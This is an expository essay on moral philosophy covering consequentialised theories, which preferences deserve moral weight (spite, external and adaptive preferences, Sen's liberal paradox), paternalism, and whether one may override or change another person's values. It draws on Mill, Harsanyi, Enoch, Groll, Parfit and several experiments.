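*Dominance* requires that if one option is right and another wrong when both are available, the second is never right when the first is available. Brown gives an example of a theory that violates this requirement, on which an act is right if it produces at least 80% of the highest total welfare available. If Ben can produce 120, 100 or 80, he must produce at least 96, so 100 is permissible and 80 is wrong. If he can produce 100, 80 or 60, he must produce at least 80, so both 100 and 80 are permissible. No fixed ranking can place 100 above 80 in the first case and level with it in the second.

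Brown thinks these failures are good news for consequentialism. If it were compatible with every moral theory, accepting it would commit nobody to anything.

### Does the rewriting explain anything?

The encyclopedia points out that the same method works in other directions. Suppose a Kantian says that an act is right if and only if it shows proper respect for humanity. If we add that an act shows proper respect if and only if it maximises pleasure, we get a Kantian theory that agrees with Bentham about which acts are right. Hurley likewise argues that theories which can be consequentialised can also be "deontologised". So the fact that we can rewrite the ban on lying as a ranking doesn't show that the ranking makes lying wrong.

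Ross and the British philosopher E. F. Carritt thought that a broken promise is bad only because breaking it is wrong. If they are right, the low rank of the outcome can't explain why Ben's lie is wrong. Consequentialisers who think their rankings do explain why acts are wrong reply that people have a special responsibility for their own actions, and that this is why Ben ought to prefer the outcome in which he doesn't lie.

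Christopher Howard objects that this makes Ben look self-indulgent, as if he cared mainly about keeping his hands clean. A variant of the case, similar to ones Kamm has discussed, supports Howard's objection. Suppose a man has poisoned five people, regrets it, and can now save them only by killing a sixth for her organs. If he wanted to kill as few people as possible, he would kill her. Most people think that would be wrong. A consequentialiser can get this verdict by having the man rank outcomes first by whether he kills *now*, but it is hard to see why he should care so much about that unless the sixth person has a claim on him.

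Consequentialisers such as Douglas Portmore can accept that she has one. They can say that the man owes her respect and therefore ought to prefer not to use her. On their account, this preference puts the outcome in which he kills her lower on his ranking, which makes killing her wrong. This is consistent, but the ranking seems unnecessary. If we know that he owes her respect and that killing her for her organs would violate it, we already know why he shouldn't.

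A ranking may still be useful when people are uncertain. Suppose Ben is 90% sure that a comforting story about his and Ada's grandfather is true, and wonders whether to tell it to her as fact. An absolute ban on lying doesn't determine how much risk of misleading her he may take. Lazar's method would let him weigh the 10% chance of misleading her against the comfort. But it works only if misleading her is only finitely bad, since even a tiny chance of something infinitely bad would outweigh any amount of comfort.

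## Which of a person's values have a claim on others

Ben can weigh Ada's comfort against the risk of misleading her because her comfort plainly matters. But people also want things that seem to deserve no weight, and a preference utilitarian has to decide which wants to count. Those who would rather share or honour others' values face a similar question. Kant held that people should not adopt others' immoral ends, and Ada's consent means less if somebody has bullied her into wanting what she agrees to.

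### Spite

Suppose Gus, a rival collector, hates Ada and would love to see her workshop burn down. A utilitarian could count his wish along with hers and still oppose the fire, since she would lose far more than he would gain. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart was willing to count even sadistic pleasure. He imagined a universe whose only inhabitant wrongly believes there are other beings in agony and is delighted by their suffering. Smart thought this better than a universe in which the same being grieved over the imagined agony.

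Smart's universe contains no victims. When there are real victims, the pleasure of enough spectators can outweigh their suffering. If a public beating lowers the victim's utility by 500 units and raises each spectator's by 1, it increases total utility once there are at least 501 spectators. Hare accepted a result of this kind for his fanatic.

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi argued that sadism, envy, resentment and malice should not count, because utilitarians help people out of general goodwill, and no amount of goodwill towards Gus could oblige anyone to help him hurt Ada. In Harsanyi's view, Gus still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality".

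This kind of exclusion is called *laundering* preferences. Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, points out that someone who looks only at utility can't distinguish feeding a starving person from indulging someone's sadism. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, reports another of Goodin's reasons for laundering, that society offends people's self-respect and dignity when it lets other people's mean motives influence its decisions.

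Critics object that laundering preferences brings in a moral standard from outside. Utilitarians traditionally work out what is good for people before they say what is right. If we must know that malice is wrong before we can add up preferences, we can't use the total to explain why it is wrong. Rawls accepted the reverse order. *Consistency between taste* opens by quoting his view that principles of right limit which satisfactions have value.

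Harsanyi has a partial answer. His principle of preference autonomy concerns what is good for Gus, so he can admit that a fire would give Gus what he wants while denying that this gives anyone else a reason to want one. Goodwill already has a place in his theory, since he thinks it is why we care about people's preferences at all. But goodwill towards everyone doesn't explain why Gus's pleasure should count for nothing, rather than just for less than Ada's loss. Suppose lightning burns down the workshop and nobody could have prevented it. Someone who wished everybody well might be glad that at least Gus was pleased. Most of us would say that his pleasure makes things no better, but we would say so because we think malice is bad, not because we wish Gus well.

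Applying Harsanyi's list also takes moral judgement. Someone who wants to tax yachts may envy their owners or may think the tax is fair. A woman who resents her employer for cheating her wants wages he owes her, and we can distinguish her resentment from Gus's spite only if we know who wronged whom. Harsanyi admitted in a footnote that utilitarians still needed a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate. Until they have one, it is unclear which preferences the Pareto condition in his theorem should cover.

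Believers in side constraints have less trouble with Gus, because Ada's rights forbid burning down her workshop, however much he wants it burned down. Their answer also relies on a moral standard, but they never claimed to do without one.

### Wanting things for other people

Harsanyi later excluded all *external preferences*, kind as well as cruel. He was following the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who distinguished these preferences, which are about other people's goods and opportunities, from *personal preferences*, which are about one's own.

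Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that counting external preferences, which are preferences about what other people get, lets some people count twice. One of his examples is a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. Suppose ten residents want to swim and twelve want to see plays, all equally strongly. Another five never swim but admire athletes and want them to have a pool. If the town counts everyone, the pool wins by 15 to 12, although more people would use the theatre. Dworkin thought that each swimmer then benefits from his own preference and from an admirer's. Counting external preferences can also make members of a minority lose out because their neighbours despise them.

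The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that counting the admirers' preferences doesn't count anyone twice. The swimmers and their admirers are fifteen different people with one preference each, and the town would treat the admirers as if they didn't matter if it ignored them. Hart is right that each person is counted only once, but Dworkin still has a point that counting such preferences gives popular people an unfair advantage. If two patients need the same hospital bed, and one has forty friends who want him to get it, counting the friends' preferences seems unfair to the patient who has no friends.

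Generous people can also lose out when we count their external preferences. Sobel illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, in which Desdemona and Iago must divide a cake. Iago wants all of it. Desdemona would gladly eat it all if the rest would go to waste, but she prefers an even split because she thinks it is fair. If we split the difference between their preferences, Iago gets three-quarters of the cake.

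Suppose Desdemona believes that morality requires splitting the difference, and so comes to prefer the quarter she has been left with. If she adopts each new compromise as her preference, splitting the difference again leaves her with an eighth, then a sixteenth, and eventually almost nothing. The economist Kenneth Arrow, who helped found the theory of combining people's preferences into a social decision, wrote that "penalizing altruists hardly seems reasonable", but that he found it hard to state a coherent position.

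Excluding external preferences gives a better result. Desdemona and Iago each have a personal preference for the whole cake, so they get half each. The term "double counting" fits this case better than the swimming pool, because Desdemona had already allowed for Iago's appetite when she settled on an even split, and the compromise then allowed for it again.

The two kinds of preference are often hard to separate, though. The father at the Bavarian school would rather not raise his children in a more religious town. That preference is about his own family's life, but also about how his neighbours live.

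### The prude and the lewd

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), Sen showed that external preferences also cause trouble for anyone who wants both to respect people's private choices and to give them what they unanimously prefer. His example involves a prude, a lewd man and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sex scenes. There are three possible outcomes: the prude reads it (a), the lewd man reads it (b) or nobody does (c).

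The prude wants nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than expose the lewd man to it. The lewd man would enjoy reading it, but he would rather the prude had to.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | c (nobody) | a (prude) | b (lewd) |
| Lewd | a (prude) | b (lewd) | c (nobody) |

We want to rank the options for society as a whole. Suppose each man's preference decides the ranking of two options that differ only in whether he himself reads the book. Suppose also that if both men prefer one option to another, the one they prefer ranks higher.

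1. Options a and c differ only in whether the prude reads the book. He prefers not to, so c is better than a.
2. Options b and c differ only in whether the lewd reads it. He prefers to, so b is better than c.
3. Both men prefer a to b, so a is better than b.
4. So a is better than b, b is better than c, and c is better than a.

Whichever option we choose, another is better. Sen proved more generally that if people may have any preferences at all, no method of social choice can both respect unanimous preferences and let at least two people each decide even one private matter. A preference utilitarian avoids the cycle by rejecting the first two steps. She gives the book to whoever would produce the most total satisfaction by reading it, so neither man has the final say over his own reading.

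In the example, each man's private choice has a large effect on the other. If the lewd man picks up a book that nobody was going to read, the prude gets his last choice instead of his first. The same happens to the lewd man if the prude refuses to read the book and it stays on the shelf.

Sen noted in a reply the following year that early critics accepted his proof but denied that he had defined liberalism correctly. Nozick's solution also rejects Sen's definition. He held that rights let people settle certain matters for themselves rather than rank outcomes, and that society can then rank only the options that remain. The prude declines the book, the lewd reads it, and the result is b. This avoids the cycle and fits Nozick's view of rights as side constraints, but the prude and the lewd would both still have preferred a. Nozick can reply that they are free to make a deal to bring about a.

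Gibbard built such deals into his account of rights. Karni's *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* describes Gibbard's rights as alienable, meaning people can give them up. If the prude insists on c rather than a, the lewd will use his own right to get b, which the prude likes even less than a. So the prude does better to waive his right. The lewd has no such reason to waive his, because c is the worst outcome for him. Without the prude's claim, a is better than b and b is better than c, so the prude reads the book.

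Both men prefer this to Nozick's result, but it is a strange way to protect liberty, because it requires the man who dislikes the book to read it and prevents the man who would enjoy it from doing so. Someone may also have to check that the prude actually reads it. *The Distribution of Rights in Society* proposes other ways of weakening rights to make them consistent with unanimity, but acknowledges that these also have deficiencies.

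Sen concluded that we shouldn't always follow unanimous preferences. In his example, a prude and a lewd man both prefer that the prude alone reads a book rather than the lewd man alone, but only because each wants to control what the other reads. If the lewd man alone reads it, each gets what he wants for his own reading. Sen later suggested that someone who cares about other people's liberty may have such a preference and not want it to count. If the lewd man says that he would love the prude to read the book but that it is none of his business, there is no longer a unanimous preference to respect, and the lewd man should be the one to read it.

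This seems the best of the three solutions, because it explains why the two men's agreement deserves so little weight. But it depends on at least one of them holding back. If neither will, we have to decide for them which of their preferences count.

### Wanting too little

Some people want too little for themselves. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, discusses a woman in a very conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She approves of her own preference without reservation. If we satisfied it, we would give her food to the men. Harsanyi's test of true preferences may not help her, since she could know all the facts, reason about them carefully, and still have the same preference.

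Preferences like hers are known as *adaptive*, a term from the philosopher Jon Elster. His main example was the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A teenager who lacks the talent to be a great composer may study philosophy and still wish she could compose, in which case she has merely settled for second best. Her preference is adaptive only if she comes to think she would choose philosophy even if she had the talent, although she has learned nothing new about either career.

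Enoch thinks adapting in this way is somewhat irrational, like believing the number of stars is even because someone offered you money to believe it. The money isn't evidence about the stars. Similarly, the teenager would be happier if she stopped longing to compose, but that doesn't make composing less worthwhile. Still, adapting can make life bearable, and the teenager's preference is no less her own. So irrationality isn't what makes the hungry woman's preference suspect.

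The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt suggested that a desire is someone's own if she wants to have it and to act on it. The hungry woman passes this test, but perhaps only because she has been so thoroughly oppressed. What she wants cannot be the problem by itself, since another woman might give away her food out of love, in a place where nobody expected it of her. And if someone used unjust means to replace another person's bad preference with a good one, the new preference would still not be fully that person's own.

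Enoch therefore looks at how the preference arose. He thinks it is less than fully autonomous if an injustice towards the person shaped it in the appropriate way. The fox's preference would be suspect if the grapes had belonged to him and Aesop had stolen them. But if kidnappers lock a man in a room with a piano and he learns to love playing it, that love is still his own, because it has nothing to do with the injustice of keeping him there. The worse the injustice and the larger its part in producing a preference, the less autonomous the preference is. A person can also make such a preference her own, perhaps by understanding where it came from and endorsing it anyway.

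Enoch uses this account to explain when consent loses some of its force. He thinks consent matters because it helps people live by their own deep commitments, which he calls *nonalienation*, and have the last word about their lives, which he calls *sovereignty*. Mill condemned Mormon polygamy but opposed suppressing it, partly because the women entered these marriages voluntarily. Enoch thinks Mill should also have asked what had shaped their wills. If a woman agrees to become a man's third wife only because injustice has made her want it, her consent doesn't express commitments of her own and may not have its full force. Similarly, we have some reason to help a friend even with an ill-conceived project, but less if he wants it only because others have treated him unjustly.

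She might well find this insulting, and say that she knows what she wants and that strangers have no business telling her otherwise. Enoch answers that the fault lies in her circumstances, not in her, and that he doesn't deny she is a responsible agent. He also accepts that disregarding her choice would violate her sovereignty. She may not have adapted at all. If being a third wife is the best of her bad options, she is choosing sensibly, and taking that option away would make things worse. Her consent still wouldn't excuse the people who left her with so few options. It can be very hard to tell from outside whether she has adapted.

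Enoch's account may also cast doubt on too many values. Suppose a woman campaigns for equal pay because her employer underpaid her for years. The underpayment shaped her commitment precisely because it was unjust, but nobody would think the commitment any less hers. Enoch could say that she has since made it her own, or that the injustice didn't shape it in the appropriate way, but he admits he can't fully explain what the appropriate way is. The third wife could fairly ask why outsiders examine the history of her values but not the campaigner's.

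We can sometimes use Enoch's point without much risk of insult. For example, a relief worker who knows why the hungry woman asks for so little could still offer her a full ration. The worker would not be treating her modest request as proof that she is owed less than the men, and the woman could refuse the offer.

### A say in how one counts

Promoting only people's welfare, and ignoring their preferences about the world at large, might avoid these problems, but Sobel argues that it would leave out too much of what they care about. He asks whether you would rather save 10,000 acres of rain forest or get an important boost to your career. You could choose the forest without believing that this choice would be better for you.

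This creates a dilemma for anyone who thinks a person's welfare consists in getting what they prefer. If every informed preference counts toward welfare, the self-sacrifice Darwall described is impossible. If only some count, promoting a person's welfare ignores some of what matters most to them.

It is also hard to say which preferences bear on a person's welfare. Excluding moral preferences isn't enough, because people also make sacrifices for a team or a country. Sobel imagines wanting to maximise the welfare of everyone named David, a preference that is neither moral nor directly connected with his own welfare. Mark Overvold proposed counting only desires that couldn't be satisfied at a given time unless the person existed then. But this test would include someone's desire to keep her own promises, which is hardly self-interested.

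Sobel proposes the *autonomy principle* instead. Each person gets some weight in the moral calculation. She doesn't choose how much, but she decides which of her concerns it counts towards, knowing how the calculation will combine it with other people's weight.

Sobel compares this to a group of friends choosing a film. "I'd like us to see this one" may mean that the group ought to see it, all things considered, or it may just be a vote. Desdemona gave the first kind of answer when the people dividing the cake needed the second. If she had understood how they would use her answer, she would have asked for the whole cake. The principle also suggests a fair way to treat the people who admire athletes. They may use their weight to support the swimming pool, but then they can't use it again for something they want for themselves.

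Some philosophers think that only part of a person's welfare has a claim on others. Thomas Nagel wrote that anyone has a reason to want his headache to stop, but not everyone has a reason to want him to reach the top of Kilimanjaro, however badly he wants to. Scanlon argued that a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god still has a stronger claim to others' help in getting enough to eat than in building the monument. Sobel replies that this affects how much help the man should get, not what he may use it for. If we owe him a fixed amount, it is hard to see why he shouldn't spend it on the monument.

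Sen raised a more difficult case, an idealist ready to sacrifice his own well-being completely for a cause. It doesn't follow that others may ignore his well-being as long as they don't harm the cause. Sobel calls this a powerful objection and suggests that people's basic needs should always count, whether or not they ask for this, but that less important interests need not. If the idealist wants the rain forest to count rather than his interest in great coffee, we can reasonably give the coffee no weight. If someone leaves out her own needs because she has learned to think herself unworthy of attention, Sobel would question whether that choice was autonomous.

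The autonomy principle doesn't solve the problem of Gus, who might give all his weight to burning down Ada's workshop. Better information might not change his mind, so we would still have to exclude his wish by appealing to Harsanyi's goodwill or Ada's rights. But the principle supports Ada's wish to finish the 1930s set. She can ask Ben to give it more weight than her savings, and even some weight against her eyesight, but he shouldn't stop caring whether she goes blind.

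## Whether one may override or change someone's values

Suppose Ada won't give up soldering, and Ben is afraid that she will go blind. He could override her values by hiding her soldering iron, or change them by finding a way to make her love the viola instead. She can complain if he hides the iron, because she still wants to use it, but if he changes her values thoroughly enough, she may have no wish to complain.

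### The damaged bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that people may interfere with someone's freedom only to prevent harm to others, a rule now known as the *harm principle*. Under it, Ben may argue with Ada, plead with her and tell her she is a fool, but he may not hide the iron for her own good. Mill didn't apply the principle to children or, notoriously, to societies he considered backward.

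Mill gave several reasons for letting adults live in their own way. They usually care more about their own lives than anyone else does, and know their own circumstances better, so outsiders tend to interfere badly. People also develop their judgement, like their muscles, by using it. And Mill thought that a person's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", even if some other way would be better in itself.

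Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who objected to counting external preferences) divides Mill's arguments in *Paternalism* into utilitarian ones and ones that give free choice an absolute value. He points out that the utilitarian arguments establish only a presumption against interfering. If Ben were an eye surgeon who had watched a hundred hobbyists make Ada's choice and regret it, the presumption would be weak. Even someone who cares only about freedom may allow exceptions. Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up.

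Mill also allowed a passer-by to hold back a man who is about to step onto a damaged bridge, if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* explains that a *soft paternalist* would hold him only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would then let him cross if he still wanted to. A *hard paternalist* would sometimes stop him even then.

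The American philosopher Joel Feinberg defended the soft view. He thought a choice was less than fully voluntary if it came from coercion, ignorance, a disturbed state of mind, bad reasoning or haste. Hardly any choice passes all these tests, so a soft paternalist has to decide how voluntary is enough. Richard Arneson objected that a great deal depends on whether a choice falls just above or just below that line. Ben could easily persuade himself that Ada isn't thinking straight. Davies notes in *Paternalism and Evaluative Shift* that the ground for interfering may often be a hunch that the other person can't really be competent.

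In *Against Autonomy*, Conly draws the opposite lesson from human irrationality. She argues that people so often defeat their own goals that a government could help them by stopping them from acting on their decisions. This is a good argument for stopping a smoker who wants to live to ninety and keeps putting off quitting. It doesn't apply to Ada if she knows what soldering is doing to her eyes and thinks the radios are worth it, because she isn't mistaken about how to reach her goals.

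Some measures help people avoid hasty decisions without stopping anyone who is determined. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) classes waiting periods as choice-preserving because people can still eventually do what they like. If Ada were sure she wanted to empty her savings account, having to wait a week would do her little harm.

### Meat in the stew

Dev, a vegan, shares a house with Carla. She thinks he looks pale, so she secretly adds beef to his stew. He enjoys it, feels better the next day and never finds out. Carla hasn't forced him to do anything, and she may well have improved his health, but most people would think she had wronged him.

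The philosopher Seana Shiffrin's account of paternalism explains why. According to Begon's *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, Shiffrin holds that one person acts paternalistically towards another when, in a matter that concerns his interests or is legitimately his to control, she substitutes her judgement for his because she thinks hers is better. What Dev eats is his to control, and Carla took the decision from him because she thought she would choose better.

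On this account, paternalism needn't involve force. Someone who refuses to help a friend put up shelves because she thinks learning carpentry would be good for him is being paternalistic, but not if she refuses because she is busy. She can also be paternalistic while agreeing with him about what is good for him. If he wants to stop smoking and she hides his cigarettes without asking, she is being paternalistic because she doubts his willpower, even though she trusts his judgement.

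More controversially, Shiffrin thinks a paternalist needn't be acting for the other person's good. In one of her examples, a conference participant interrupts someone's question because he thinks he can put it more eloquently. Few philosophers would call that paternalism. But Dev's case supports her, because he may be vegan for the animals' sake rather than his own. If Carla fed him beef because she thought his concern for cows was silly, she would disrespect him just as much as if she did it because she was worried about his iron levels.

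Jonathan Quong objects that Shiffrin's account misses some clear cases of paternalism. Suppose he refuses to lend a friend £50 because he fears the friend will spend it on heroin. That looks paternalistic, but the £50 is Quong's to control. Begon answers that Quong is trying to influence what the friend does to his own body, which is the friend's business. This seems right, but she agrees with Quong that Shiffrin still needs to say which matters are whose business.

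Quong defines paternalism as trying to benefit someone because of a negative judgement about their ability to look after their own good. He thinks this treats the other person as an inferior. But the negative judgement may be correct. In LSE's *Identity Threat*, Tina substitutes her own judgement for Ursula's about Ursula's education. Ursula may admit that Tina is better at choosing where to study, but she won't admit that this entitles Tina to guide her choice. Dev could likewise concede that Carla knows more about nutrition. Carla's kindness still matters, since Fox (2019) argues that a paternalist who acts out of care is less blameworthy, even when she violates someone's autonomy.

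### Bob, Carl and the feeding tube

One can disrespect someone's will even while doing what he wants because he wants it. Groll shows this in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (2012) with two patients who need a feeding tube to survive. Bob has had a stroke but understands the operation, thinks it isn't worth the risk and refuses. Carl also refuses, but he is confused about where he is, doesn't grasp the risks and believes conspiracy theories about his doctor. He has never been competent to make such decisions.

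Someone else has to decide for Carl, and that person should take his refusal seriously. Forcing the operation on him might terrify him so much that it did more harm than good. Having some say in his own life may also be part of what makes his life go well. Suppose the tube would do Carl 10 units of good and the struggle would do him 12 units of harm. Then he shouldn't have the operation, though he should if the tube would do him 20 units of good.

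Neither number matters in Bob's case, because his refusal settles the question. Suppose his doctor compares them anyway, finds that his wishes outweigh the benefit, and tells him she has decided not to operate because he doesn't want her to. He could fairly reply that it wasn't her decision to make. In Groll's terms, she has treated his will as *substantially* decisive, meaning the weightiest reason. She should have treated it as *structurally* decisive, meaning that it removes his own good from her deliberations about whether to operate.

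*Paternalism and Exclusion* disputes that respect can rule out acting for someone's benefit. Groll's view does let the doctor keep trying to change Bob's mind for his own good. A consequentialist could also accept the view as a rule for doctors, if patients do better when doctors follow it. But she can't say that Bob's will matters only because of how much weight it has.

Groll is less sure why some paternalism is wrong and some isn't. He imagines two company owners who ban trans fats from the staff cafeteria for their employees' health. Eleanor does it although all her employees object. Zella does it because her employees ask her to and she agrees the ban would be good for them, but she doesn't think she needs their permission. Neither owner treats her employees' will as settling the question, yet only Eleanor seems to do wrong. Groll suggests that paternalism is wrong when it rests partly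 on a belief that someone capable of sound judgement will probably fail to use it. Eleanor believes this about her employees, but Zella doesn't. Carl isn't capable of sound judgement about the operation, so deciding for him doesn't insult him.

Groll's suggestion explains the cafeteria case well but the hospital case less well. Suppose Bob's doctor thought his refusal was sensible but operated anyway, because she thought a longer life would also be good for him. She would wrong him even though she didn't doubt his judgement, because it is his body. Groll accepts that his suggestion explains less when the person clearly has a right to decide. He also leaves open why it should be wrong to doubt someone's judgement when the doubt is justified, and says the answer depends on what makes autonomy valuable.

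### What people do when they can intervene

Economists have tested how willing people are to restrict each other's choices. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) asked 303 people in Cologne to decide which options a later participant could have. One set of options was €15 in six months; €3 now and €10 in six months; or €5 now and €1 in six months. The 303 people could remove options, advise against them or write a message, and their own pay didn't depend on what they did.

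Participants who could remove another person's options removed the most impatient one 33% of the time and the most patient one 5% of the time, and 38% of them never removed anything. Since they could have given advice instead, those who removed options apparently didn't trust the other person to take it. They generally believed that their restrictions helped. They imposed slightly more patience when all the payments came at least a week later, so they weren't protecting people from the lure of immediate cash. They paid some attention to what the other person wanted, and were stricter with people who said they were impatient and unhappy about it than with people who were content to be impatient.

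More patient participants also imposed more patience on others, and participants overestimated how often other people would choose as they did. The same pattern appeared in their views on real policies. For example, lighter drinkers were more in favour of raising alcohol taxes in another jurisdiction. Ben, who plays the piano and is sure that Ada would be happier playing music, should worry that he is projecting his own preferences onto her.

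People may also be paternalistic in what they give. In a Swedish experiment by Jacobsson, Johannesson and Borgquist (2007), people donated more to smokers with diabetes when the gift was nicotine patches than when it was money. A smoker who wants patches can buy them with money, so someone who cared only about satisfying smokers' preferences would have no reason to favour patches. But giving patches doesn't override anyone's choice, since the smoker can choose not to use them.

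Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023), in *Free to Fail?*, ran two experiments with more than 14,000 Americans. Each participant decided whether to intervene in someone else's choice between a certain $4 and a gamble with equal chances of $10 and nothing. The participant knew that the other person had the odds wrong and was about to take the gamble, but would have preferred the $4 if he had known the true odds. Some participants could tell him the odds and let him choose, while others could only take away his choice and give him the $4.

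In the first experiment, with 8,004 people, 86% were willing to correct the other person's mistake about the odds when he had miscalculated them, and 88% when someone had misinformed him. Only 34% and 30%, respectively, were willing to take away his choice, although he would have ended up with the same $4. Republicans behaved much like the other participants.

The second experiment helps explain the gap. Some participants had to pick an option for the other person outright, and about 70% of them picked the $4. Since only about 35% of people would take away his choice to give him the $4, Bartling and colleagues estimate that about another 34% think the $4 is better for him but won't impose it. Another 17.5% wouldn't intervene at all, apparently because they think he would be better off with the gamble, which pays $5 on average.

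Mill would not object to correcting someone's mistake, so the 86% needn't be paternalists in a sense he would oppose. It is more surprising that about two-thirds of the participants who could stop the gambler but not warn him chose not to, because he, like the man at the bridge, was about to get something he didn't want. These participants seem to be stricter than Mill about leaving people alone, though they might have been less strict if the gambler had stood to lose his life rather than $4.

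### A new craving every morning

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines being offered an addictive drug that causes a craving for another dose every morning. The craving isn't unpleasant unless it goes unsatisfied for an hour, so in forty years an addict would painlessly satisfy about 14,600 very strong desires that she would otherwise never have had. Parfit thought almost nobody would accept the offer. The example is a problem for preference utilitarians as well as for desire theories of welfare.

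In "Utilitarianism and Preference Change" (1989), the British political philosopher Brian Barry asked more generally whether utilitarians should manufacture preferences that are easy to satisfy. Suppose Ada longs to restore ten particular radios, each with a desire of strength 10, but can afford only four, so her satisfied desires total 40. If Ben could slip her a pill that made her want ten cheap jigsaws just as strongly instead, she could afford them all, the total would rise to 100, and the money she saved could go to the forty strangers. Harsanyi's test of true preferences wouldn't rule this out, because the new desires could pass it.

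One reply is to count only the preferences people already have. Ada doesn't want jigsaws now, so on this view, giving her a desire for them and then satisfying it does nothing for her. But some preferences matter before they exist. A man of twenty may not care about his old age, but he will want a pension at seventy. We could instead count the preferences people will have whatever we do, and ignore those we create. But then a father does nothing wrong by teaching his daughter to long for a career he knows she can never have.

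The German philosopher Christoph Fehige avoids this problem by treating preferences like debts. Creating a desire and then satisfying it adds nothing good, just as borrowing £100 and repaying it leaves the borrower no richer. Creating a desire and leaving it unsatisfied makes things worse. This explains why the drug isn't a benefit and why the father acts badly. Unfortunately, it still supports giving Ada the pill, because the pill would remove her desires for the six radios she can't afford. It would equally support a pill that made her forget those six radios.

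The best of these replies is Parfit's own, which counts people's preferences about their lives as a whole, or about large parts of them, rather than adding up every desire. Almost everyone would prefer a life without the addiction, however many cravings the addict gets to satisfy. Ada would presumably prefer a life with four restored radios and some disappointment to a contented life of jigsaws. But people's preferences about their whole lives can change too. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the state conditions its citizens from infancy to be glad of the lives it has planned for them. If Ben's pill changed Ada's preferences as thoroughly, she would wake up preferring a life of jigsaws, and we would have to decide whether her earlier or her later preference counts.

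### Grateful afterwards

One argument for letting the later Ada decide is that many adults are grateful to a parent who made them practise an instrument they hated. If Ada thanked Ben for the pill, it might seem odd to object on her behalf.

But the pill would produce her gratitude along with her love of jigsaws. If gratitude were enough, the most thorough manipulation would be the easiest to justify. Ben also couldn't use her gratitude to choose a pill, since Ada would be glad to love jigsaws after one pill, the viola after another, and radios if she took neither. The musician's gratitude is worth more because it wasn't guaranteed. She could have concluded, as some people do, that all those hours at the piano were a waste of her childhood.

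With an adult, it seems better to ask before changing their values. If Ada were tired of longing for radios she couldn't afford and asked Ben to help her lose interest in them, he would be carrying out her values by changing them. A smoker who takes medicine to stop his cravings does the same for himself. Ada can still drop her present values if she finds she no longer cares about them, but Ben shouldn't change them for her without asking.

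A preference utilitarian can accept part of this. Ada's wish to keep loving radios may be one of her strongest preferences, so it counts heavily against the pill. But it is only one preference, and the strangers who would get her savings have preferences too. To rule out the pill however much good it would do, short of preventing a catastrophe, he would have to treat Ada's refusal the way Bob's doctor should treat Bob's.

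### Concerts, arguments and pills

Ben may still try to change Ada's mind by arguing with her, and few people would object if he took her to hear a string quartet. It is harder to say how these methods differ from the pill.

Honesty isn't enough to make influence respectful, because a manipulator can mislead someone with carefully chosen truths. It also isn't enough that the influence would still work if its target knew about it. The encyclopedia describes a road where painted lines are closer together than usual before a sharp bend, so drivers feel they are going faster than they are and slow down. A driver who knows about the lines might still brake, but nobody has given her a reason to slow down.

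A better test is whether the method depends on Ada's own assessment of what Ben is offering. His arguments fail if she finds them bad, and the concert fails if the music bores her. The pill could make her value jigsaws or counting grass just as easily as the viola. By this test, manipulation is a matter of degree. An advertisement that shows a beautiful couple beside a car tells the buyer little about the car, but she can still take a test drive and dislike it.

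Even good arguments can be disrespectful. Shiffrin thinks that reasoning with people respects their agency. George Tsai replies that someone can offer reasons because he doesn't trust another person to find or weigh them herself, and can do it before she has had the chance. Suppose Ada has set aside Sunday to think about whether to finish the museum set, and Ben turns up at breakfast with a folder of accurate figures. She could reasonably be annoyed, but she can tell him to come back on Monday, so this is much less serious than the pill.

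Children are a harder case, because parents start shaping their values before the children can assess them. No parent can avoid this, since a child whose parents taught him nothing would pick up his values from somebody else. But parents can leave him able to reject what they taught him. A mother who teaches her son her religion and also teaches him to read widely and argue risks that he will lose his faith. Someone who only wanted to make his beliefs permanent would not take that risk.

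### When one side can predict the answer

Asking beforehand works only if the person's answer is their own. In *Consent across power differentials*, Ramana Kumar asks how to respect the wishes of someone over whom you have a great deal of control. This is hard because you can manipulate any sign of what they want, perhaps without meaning to. Kumar's example is a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in different surroundings. He will ask to go to the park if she mentions it while the sun is out, but he will ask to paint if she gets out the paints first. Even if she sincerely wants to do whatever he chooses, she can still determine his choice.

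Good intentions don't remove this problem. Scobie, the benefactor who pitied his wife, could have asked for her consent at every step while steering her answers out of kindness. The problem also isn't limited to adaptive preferences. Kumar lists kinds of power that can produce it, including money, allies, knowledge, speed and the ability to plan further ahead.

The babysitter can't avoid influencing the child, but she can avoid choosing her words to get a particular answer. If she has already determined his answer, it can't settle the question. This isn't a complete solution, since she may favour the park without noticing, and nobody else can check her motives. Kumar therefore emphasises what happens after the child agrees. The child needs to be able to change his mind, object, and notice things he couldn't have foreseen when he said yes. But the babysitter may be able to predict and shape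 his objections too. Kumar suggests that the only true solution may be to reduce the difference in power and make decisions jointly, but doubts that the difference can ever disappear completely.

With a four-year-old it certainly can't, but the babysitter can still make herself easier to resist. She can tell him about options he doesn't know of, let another adult hear what he says when she isn't in the room, and put off anything he couldn't undo later. These steps don't prove that his choices are his own, but they make it harder for her to make them all for him.

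Adults give hollow consent too. Lillehammer, in *Autonomy, consent and the “non-ideal” case*, mentions generous people who are too anxious to say no, and the terms that everyone accepts when buying a plane ticket online. But he thinks it can be worth asking even someone whose judgement is poor. Suppose a carer asks a man with dementia whether she can make his bed, and he says he is too busy. She will make it eventually, whatever he says, but if she comes back in half an hour, her asking has let him have some effect on how his morning goes.

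## How agents with conflicting values can settle what to do

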